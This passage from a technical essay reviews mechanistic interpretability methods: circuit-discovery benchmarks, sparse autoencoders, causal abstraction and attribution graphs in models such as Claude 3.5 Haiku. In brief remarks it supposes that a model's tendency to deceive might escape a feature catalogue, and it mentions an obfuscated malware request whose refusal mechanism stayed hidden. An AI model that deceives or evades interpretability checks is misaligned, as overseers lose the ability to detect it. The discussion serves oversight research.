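Neither side of the debate can therefore rely on a faithfulness score alone. A high score may come from a method that inflates it, and a low one may mean that the method removed something the researcher never meant to explain. In the indirect-object task, for instance, the researcher has to decide whether the circuit should also explain why the model outputs a name at all.

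### Automatic searches

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, which is impractical for many tasks and models. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares automatic methods on four tasks and four main models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school-level science questions.

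To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit, Mueller and colleagues have it propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then calculate how far faithfulness is from 1 on average across this range, so 0 is the best possible score. These are the results in Llama-3.1 for the method that did best overall, a fast approximation of activation patching:

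| Task | Average distance from the model | Same measure for random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Colour questions | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Easier science questions | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Harder science questions | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The first two scores mostly rule out large errors. If circuits get steadily closer to the model as they grow, a score of 0.01 means a circuit with a tenth of the connections is within about 15% of the model. The results on multiple-choice questions are clearly worse, though far better than chance.

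These numbers are good evidence that a small part of an 8-billion-parameter model can be enough for a narrow task. We wouldn't expect this if every task depended on small contributions from nearly everywhere in the model. But the methods only locate connections, and nobody has said what the connections in these circuits do. A good score therefore shows only that an explanation could be limited to a small part of the model.

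The benchmark also shows the difficulty with testing parts separately. On the indirect-object task in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, measuring the exact effect of each connection gave a worse score (0.49) than approximating it (0.02, where lower is better), even though exact measurement should be more accurate. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. They add that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing.

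They also trained a model to contain a circuit they already knew. The best method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the methods make many mistakes even when there is a definite right answer.

Better methods may not remove all of these errors. A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, and larger models have far more. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) presents proofs that understanding a system through its circuits would remain computationally hard even if many practical obstacles disappeared, and that finding approximate answers is also hard. Researchers had been designing methods to search for circuits in neural networks without knowing how hard the underlying problems are. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery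 for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies complexity theory to those problems.

Checking a circuit can be hard too. Researchers can estimate faithfulness by running the circuit on a sample of prompts, but a full test of completeness has to consider every subset of its components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

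Hardness results of this kind concern what a method can guarantee for every possible network. As with the finite Ising lattices, particular cases may be much easier, and the benchmark suggests that some are. The results therefore show that nobody should expect a fast method that always finds circuits, but not that circuits in real models are impossible to find. They also don't show that starting from representations is easier, which would require a similar analysis of how hard it is to find the right concepts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

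The largest model in the benchmark has about a ninth as many parameters as Chinchilla, and all the tasks have short answers that are easy to score. Researchers have traced circuits made of features in larger commercial models, but those circuits raise different questions about what they leave out.

### Do circuits for separate tasks combine?

Even a perfect circuit for one task would cover only a small part of what a language model does. Researchers with thousands of circuits would still need to know whether the circuits keep working when run together.

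A more basic requirement is that networks divide their work into separate parts. *Break It Down* (2023) tested for this in image and language networks whose tasks combine two simpler subroutines, with mixed results. Some networks had a separate subnetwork for each subroutine. In one image network, which had to judge both the number of objects and whether they touched, the part for contact was small and self-contained, while the part for number was more spread out. In a few cases the division was no clearer than in a network with random weights.

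*Circuit Compositions* (2024) tried to combine circuits for simple string-editing tasks, such as reversing a sequence or swapping items in it. The reversal circuit solved up to 96% of reversal problems, and the swapping circuit solved 27% of the same problems. A circuit with all the components of both solved 45%, less than half as many as the reversal circuit alone.

This is some of the best evidence in the critics' favour, because here the parts interfere with each other. But the full model also contains both circuits, and it can do both tasks. Presumably it has other components that identify the task, and the combined circuit lacks them. If so, researchers could look for this missing mechanism, although studying each task separately would have given them no reason to.

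*Circuit Compositions* also reports other combined circuits that could perform tasks none of the original circuits could perform alone. Some circuits overlap in sensible ways. The circuit for repeating a sequence scored 90% on simple copying, and most of the small copying circuit lies inside the circuits for other tasks.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) merges the circuits for a task's subtasks and measures how much the result overlaps with the circuit for the whole task. Overlap is a useful first check, but two sets of components can overlap heavily and still behave differently, as the reversal example shows.

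*CircuitTree* (2026) criticises earlier work for combining at most a few circuits and testing them only on the tasks they came from. It combines circuits for individual speech sounds, taken from a classifier based on the speech model HuBERT, into a classifier for syllables. This is closer to the synthesis that Anderson thought nearly impossible, because the combined circuit has to do something that none of its parts was selected for. But the case is unusually favourable, because people already know which sounds make up a syllable.

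## Are features a higher level of description or only smaller parts?

Researchers who trace circuits in large language models now mostly use features as their units, though critics who cite Anderson often describe circuit researchers as studying individual neurons, as much of the early work on InceptionV1 did. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, "Texas" and "capital" are directions in activation space. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers can't look them up in the weights and have to posit them to explain what the network does. If Anderson was right that each level needs its own concepts, circuit researchers can reply that features are such concepts.

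Subatomic particles are an odd comparison for someone claiming to have moved up a level, though, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that. They class features as low-level compared with the circuits that features make up, and warn that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. So a feature could be a new concept in Anderson's sense or just a better-chosen part, depending largely on whether a description in terms of features is simpler than the one it replaces and still predicts what the model does.

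### Writing an activation vector as a sum

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector using a large dictionary of directions:

activation vector = constant + *f*₁ × direction 1 + *f*₂ × direction 2 + … + error

The numbers *f* say how strongly each feature is active, and nearly all of them are zero for any given word. In the basic design, an encoder calculates them by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix and applying a ReLU, and a decoder adds up the directions. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to reduce this loss:

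loss = squared length of the error + λ × sum of the *f*s

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 0.5) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using both directions gives no error, and the *f*s add up to 3.5. Dropping the second direction gives a squared error of 0.25, and the *f*s add up to 3. With λ = 0.1, keeping both gives the lower loss (0.35 against 0.55), but with λ = 1, dropping the second does (3.25 against 3.5).

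This penalty has the side effect of shrinking the activations of features that ought to stay large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by removing the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations. (Leo Gao later led the work on weight-sparse transformers.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such choices involve theoretical assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear, and anyone who keeps only the largest activations also assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. These assumptions may be good, but a sparse autoencoder will produce a list of sparse, linear features whether or not the model uses them, so researchers need separate evidence that the list is right.

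### What survives the rewriting

In one form of the reassembly test, researchers replace the activation vector at one layer with the autoencoder's sum, leave out the error, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

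By another common measure, the same autoencoder looks almost perfect. This measure compares the damage from the rewriting with the damage from setting the whole activation vector to zero:

loss recovered = (loss when zeroed − loss when rewritten) / (loss when zeroed − normal loss)

The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on a scale where setting the whole vector to zero scores 0% and keeping the original vector scores 100%. Zeroing the vector damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if the loss is 2.0 with the original vector, 12.0 with zeros and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder scores 98%. Yet a developer might have to spend several times as much on training to bring a large model's loss down from 2.2 to 2.0.

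Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give more recent figures, though for much smaller models. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, and measured recovery against zeroing the activations and against the more demanding baseline of replacing them with their average. Four of the eight show the trend:

| Features in the dictionary | Active at a time, on average | Loss recovered (zero baseline) | Loss recovered (average baseline) |
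|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Larger dictionaries help, but the last doubling gained only 0.3 percentage points on the harder measure. A dictionary of 16,384 features recovered 98.0% on that measure for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The GPT-4 result is a good reason not to take such scores as evidence of nearly complete recovery, especially as each of these tests rewrites only one layer.

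It isn't clear that a big enough dictionary would close the gap. Gao and colleagues predicted the reconstruction error much better when they assumed that some of it would remain however large the dictionary became. They had not expected this. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

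We could also reconstruct activations perfectly and learn nothing about the model. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own entry, then reconstruct each vector with a single active feature.

### No settled list of features

If features were a new level of description, we might expect researchers to agree on what they are. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They found that the sets of features learned by sparse autoencoders are neither complete nor atomic.

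To test completeness, researchers added features from a dictionary of 1,536, one at a time, to a dictionary of 768 for the same layer. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information and the combined one was counting it twice. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", and wherever it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was about 22% higher than elsewhere.

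That alone would only be a reason to use bigger dictionaries, but bigger dictionaries also tend to merge features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1), and the model represents a blue square as (1, 1). An autoencoder can reconstruct this vector exactly with either two features whose activations add up to 2, or a single "blue square" feature that points diagonally between them and has an activation of only 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature even if the model handles colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may end up with nine features when six would be enough.

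To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four components from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

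The breakdown is far from complete. The components account for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the "Einstein" direction may well represent more than "famous", "German" and "scientist". Still, the results make it hard to believe that one dictionary size gives the true list of features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits their task.

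Some philosophers think nobody should have expected a single list. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. They say researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention. They think the field can reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the lower ones are no more real than the higher ones.

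This is a good reply to anyone who demands one true decomposition, but it is a weaker defence of sparse autoencoders. Cells and organs differ in what they do, and a biologist can explain why a question about blood pressure belongs at the level of organs rather than cells. Nobody has a comparable reason for preferring a dictionary of 49,152 features to one of 24,576. Until somebody does, the size of the dictionary is more like a choice of resolution than a level of organisation.

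### Counting characters on a curve

Even a well-chosen dictionary can describe a simple thing in a complicated way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line. In fixed-width text, the model has to start a new line when the next word doesn't fit, although it receives only tokens and can't see the page. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Counting the space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

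They first traced an attribution graph. Features for the current position in the line combine with features for the line's width to activate features for the distance left. Those distance features then combine with features for the planned word to predict a line break. Ten features track the position, each active over a range that overlaps with the next. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. About two are usually active at once.

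These features are points along a curve. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting line, and just six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. A single straight direction also predicts the count well (accounting for 98.5% of the variation), but the model doesn't store the count along one direction. To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced only the part of the activation vector inside the six dimensions with its average for a different count, and this changed where the model broke the line.

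The curve also makes the next step easier to understand. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current position until it lines up with the curve for the line's width, with a fixed gap between them. Each head responds strongly when the number of characters left is about the size of its gap. Together, several heads with different gaps give a fairly precise estimate of that number. Someone with only the ten features would have to describe this step as a large table of interactions between pairs of features, an extra burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

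They also used their explanation to design inputs that disrupt the model's predictions. Some of the heads that count characters respond to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting these symbols into the ordinary prompt interfered with the heads and made the model worse at predicting a line break, even though the line was no longer than before. They tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that had a substantial effect mostly came from code or were separators of some kind.

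The study supports both sides of the debate. The description in terms of features was accurate but needlessly complicated, and understanding the mechanism required a new concept, much as Anderson would have expected. But the researchers say they probably couldn't have found the curve without the features. They first looked for directions that track quantities they had chosen, which went badly because they didn't know which quantities the model used. For example, they had not thought to separate the width of the line from the current position.

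They also make clear that little of this carries over automatically. Finding the curve took researchers a lot of time, and they could do it because people know what a character count is and can vary it at will. They relied on features alone for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word.

### What a catalogue of features could miss

The strong feature hypothesis is the view that everything a model computes with is a direction in activation space, and that people can understand each direction on its own. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and a safety team could in principle search it for dangerous features. A lot of evidence, including the Texas features, supports the weaker claim that models represent *many* things as directions, but the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from any number of such examples.

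Some variables may have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition needs to keep count of how many additions remain, but that count is not a property of anything in the input. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, so they could easily dismiss such a counter as noise.

A model's behavior may also follow a rule that the model doesn't represent anywhere. English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", but few of them could state the rule. They may have the rule stored, or their separate habits may produce the same word order without it. If a model's tendency to deceive arose in the second way, the catalogue might have no entry for deception, and searching it would give false reassurance.

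The claim that features are linear is better supported than the claim that each has one direction and one clear meaning. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that, as of 2025, no pretrained language model was known to hold a causally important variable in non-linear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. The character count also fits the claim of linearity, since its curve lies in a six-dimensional subspace that a linear map can pick out.

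Some researchers propose decomposing the weights instead of the activations, so that each unit is a piece of the computation. This is attractive because a feature for "Texas" doesn't by itself explain how the model recognises Texas. Gurnee and colleagues mention large-scale structure in the weights as one possible way to reduce the complexity tax. But a long list of weight components, like a long list of features, might not make the model any simpler to understand.

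### Do millions of features replace the details?

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) offer a criterion for a higher level of description. They take "different" in Anderson's title to mean new, coarser variables with rules of their own. An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without knowing where any molecule is. These properties "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once the engineer knows the properties, molecular details add nothing essential to the prediction.

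Krakauer and colleagues would say that a language model has an emergent capability only if somebody finds such variables inside the network. This is stricter than the usual meaning in AI research, where people often call an ability emergent because it appears suddenly in larger models. For example, one model with 13 billion parameters scored 8% on three-digit addition, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues say such a jump is not enough, because it doesn't show that the network has reorganised in a way that permits a simpler description.

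By this criterion, a dictionary of features gets a mixed result. The largest GPT-2 dictionary simplifies the activation at any one word, replacing a vector of 768 numbers with about 44 active features. But its encoder and decoder matrices contain about 151 million numbers, more than the whole model has parameters, and they describe only one layer. The features also don't fully screen off the details, since the rewritten activations make the model's predictions worse.

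The large number of features does not by itself rule them out as a higher level of description. Chemists know of many millions of compounds, but a modest number of principles about how atoms bond lets them predict a great deal about compounds they have never seen. Researchers have very few such principles for features and mostly work out how features interact one prompt at a time. Krakauer and colleagues quote Lindsey and colleagues as saying that faithfully describing even simple responses apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

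The character count comes much closer to meeting the criterion. A single number replaces ten features and predicts much of what the model does at the end of a line, and changing that number changes the model's behaviour. It is not a complete theory even of line breaks, because Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words of more than one token.

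Krakauer and colleagues, writing before that study appeared, discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what seemed to be an internal model of the board, which would be a good example of a coarser variable. But another team described this apparent model as a large collection of separate heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on a model of the board.

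A list of features is best thought of as a list of better-chosen parts, and only some groups of features have so far led researchers to a higher-level variable. The critics' argument assumes that properties such as honesty are emergent, so they too would have to find a variable for honesty and show that it can replace the lower-level details in an explanation.

### Testing a higher-level description by swapping values

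Causal abstraction is a formal way to check such claims. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, says which part of the network holds each variable, and tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher claims that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test this, she runs the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 6), and copies the activations that supposedly hold *S* from the source run into the base run. If she is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

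The answer 12 would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the network computes *a* + *b* first. If the copied part really held *b* + *c*, the result would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. The source (4, 7, 10) is a better choice, because it gives a different answer for each possible first step:

| What the copied part holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
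| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 10 + 2 = 12 | 14 + 2 = 16 |
| *b* + *c* | 11 + 1 = 12 | 17 + 1 = 18 |

Researchers make many swaps and report the percentage in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The variable seldom has a few neurons to itself, so they also train an alignment map, which is a reversible function that transforms the activation vector so that some of its entries hold the variable. They apply the map, swap those entries, and then apply the map's inverse. Usually the map is only a rotation, which fits the assumption that features are linear.

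Causal abstraction can connect the levels of description in this debate. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a sparse autoencoder as a search for a causal abstraction of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations as compressed abstractions of circuits, and uses them to compare circuits that are too complicated to compare directly. If that is right, circuits and representations describe the same computation, circuits in detail and representations more coarsely.

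### When any explanation can pass

Choosing better inputs doesn't always leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many algorithms can match the same network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite that result and prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, *every* algorithm for a task matches *every* network that performs it if the alignment map can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any of the possible outputs.

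Since a layer's activations still identify the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and store the result in the entries that the researcher will swap. When the map converts the swapped entries back into activations, it can produce ones that make the network give the required answer. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

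Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They tested whether language models contain a variable for the order in which two names appear, using the task of choosing between the names that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. With a flexible map, the swaps worked 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a simpler network that compares pairs of inputs, the relevant variables had seemed easy to find with rotations in the early layers and hard to find in the third. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared.

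One reply is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps did not give perfect scores on random models, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But the test then depends on the assumption that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear map may miss variables that the model uses, and a more flexible map may find variables that the model doesn't use.

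Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable a researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, a more flexible kind of map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding change does not establish where in the network each variable is.

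Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is an important limitation of the theorem, but it hardly weakens the experiments, in which the maps also worked on examples held back from training. A more useful finding is that some cases need less complicated maps than others. As the largest of their language models learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A researcher could therefore report how complicated a map has to be, and run the same test on an untrained copy of the model for comparison. However, nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much.

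*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* identifies the problem as deciding which operations on a network may count as evidence for a higher-level description. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Some think arbitrary linear maps from brain activity to a computational model are already too permissive, while others think they are needlessly restrictive.

Besides restricting the map, another protection is to test what an explanation predicts about inputs that played no part in fitting it. Gurnee and colleagues chose "@@" after studying what else the counting heads respond to, and the symbols then disrupted the model's line breaks. A map that had only learned to produce the right answers to swaps would have given them no reason to try those characters.

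## What do attribution graphs reconstruct, and what do they leave out?

A list of features does not show how one feature leads to another. A sparse autoencoder might find a "Dallas" feature at one layer and a "Texas" feature at a later one, but between them are neurons that combine their inputs non-linearly and attention heads that bring in information from other words. Attribution graphs trace the connections between features for one prompt at a time. To draw a graph, researchers first replace every MLP in the model with more interpretable parts, which is a much more ambitious reconstruction than rewriting a single layer.

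### Replacing the MLPs

The replacement parts come from a transcoder, which is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. An autoencoder, by contrast, is trained to reproduce the activation vector it receives. The transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, but only a few of them are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

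Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer *L* = sum over all features at layers 1 to *L* of (activation × the direction that the feature writes at layer *L*)

This avoids a lot of repetition, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. With the cross-layer transcoder, these features appeared only at the first layer.

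Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original's attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model and its replacement on varied texts. With the largest transcoder, the same token ranked highest in both 50% of the time. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was nearly twice as large (21.7% against 11.5%), which suggests that agreement is no better there.

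### An exact copy for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record each head's attention pattern and the scaling factors used to normalise activations, and hold these fixed in the local model. At every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly.

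Holding attention and scaling fixed also makes the influence of one feature on another linear:

contribution = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it becomes active. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 7 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 3.5. The "Texas" feature's inputs might be:

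| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 3.5 |
| "state" feature | 0.5 |
| Error terms | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **5.0** |

Known sources supply 4.0 of the 5.0, so the graph explains 80% of this feature's input. The remaining 20% comes from error terms, which have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace it further back.

These gaps compound along a path. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 80% of its input from a "Texas" feature, which gets 80% of its own input from the words of the prompt, and errors supply the rest. Then only 64% of the influence on "say Austin" traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure individual steps with a completeness score, the share of inputs that come from features or words, giving more weight to the parts of the graph that matter most for the answer. They measure whole paths with a replacement score, the share of influence on the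 answer that starts at the prompt rather than at an error term. In an example graph for the small model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

### From a million links to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. An algorithm estimates how much each feature influences the answer through all possible paths, then removes the least influential ones. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a prompt about an invented acronym, this time counting everything they removed as unexplained:

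| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Most graphs are larger than this, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links after pruning. A researcher then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it, and groups features that seem to have the same role. For a prompt about the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit. The diagrams in published case studies show these groups.

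Such a diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

### Does the exact match count as reassembly?

The local model matches the original by construction. If the transcoder had no features, the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP, and the match would be just as exact. So the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. The error terms are still useful because they make the contributions add up to the real totals and show how much the features miss.

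Error terms are also constants recorded on one prompt. If somebody suppresses the "Dallas" features, the unexplained part of the original model may change, but the error terms will not.

The replacement model without error terms is closer to a reassembly test, and it agrees with the original model on 50% of the tokens tested. It is hard to say how bad that is. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This makes the test harder by excluding the easiest tokens, but it also leaves out tokens that the original got wrong, where agreement might be even lower. The test is also much stricter than replacing only one layer, because errors in early layers carry into all the later ones. Agreement improved as the researchers added features, so some of the gap is due to the size of the dictionary.

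Even perfect agreement would not mean that anyone had rebuilt the model from explained parts. The attention layers still come from the original model, and researchers have examined only a small part of the 10 million features by hand. Most people would call the diagram of a few labelled groups the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem". Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads in GPT-2 small with every other head's output replaced by its average. Nobody has done an equivalent reassembly test with the groups in the Dallas diagram, which shows the best-known circuit in a commercial model.

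### Dallas and the rabbit

The case for the diagrams therefore depends on interventions. On the Dallas prompt, swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places that are not US states. These swaps changed the answer too, but the new features sometimes had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because such places fit the circuit less naturally.

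Their second case is more surprising. They gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The graph showed that Haiku had candidates for the last word before it wrote any of the second line. At the line break before that line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the last word, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

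They tested this in several ways:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green", trying each position in the text in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku also changed the words leading up to the end of the line, so that "habit" would fit.
- They activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for instance, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

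These effects are strong evidence that the features influence the whole line, since features that merely accompanied the choice of a rhyme would not have produced them. It is less clear how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

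The rabbit example also shows what a bottom-up method can contribute. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools may be enough to test for planning once somebody suspects it. But they think coming up with the right hypothesis is usually the hard part, and their own first hypothesis in this case was wrong.

### How much the interventions confirm

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is nearly automatic. A link in the graph means that one feature writes in a direction that another feature reads. If researchers suppress the first feature and keep attention fixed, arithmetic nearly guarantees that the second will weaken, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. A better test is whether the effect continues to later features and to the answer, as it did in the Dallas and rabbit cases.

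They also ran broader checks on the small model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. In another check, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over more layers.

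The tests in the case studies are coarser. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero to alter the answer, probably because the group captures only part of the mechanism. But Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. A successful test is therefore good evidence for the outline of a diagram but much weaker evidence for any single arrow.

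### What a graph for one prompt misses

Lindsey and colleagues gained insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, partly because error terms can make up most of a graph. When they gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual inputs like this one, which are also the inputs safety researchers most need to understand. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

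Graphs also show only active features, though a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Haiku seems to have "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents a fact about somebody, it may do so because the "can't answer" features were inactive, and the graph would not show them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

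A graph for one prompt may not apply to a similar prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only "say during" features that each covered some. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, which makes it hard to tell how general the mechanism is.

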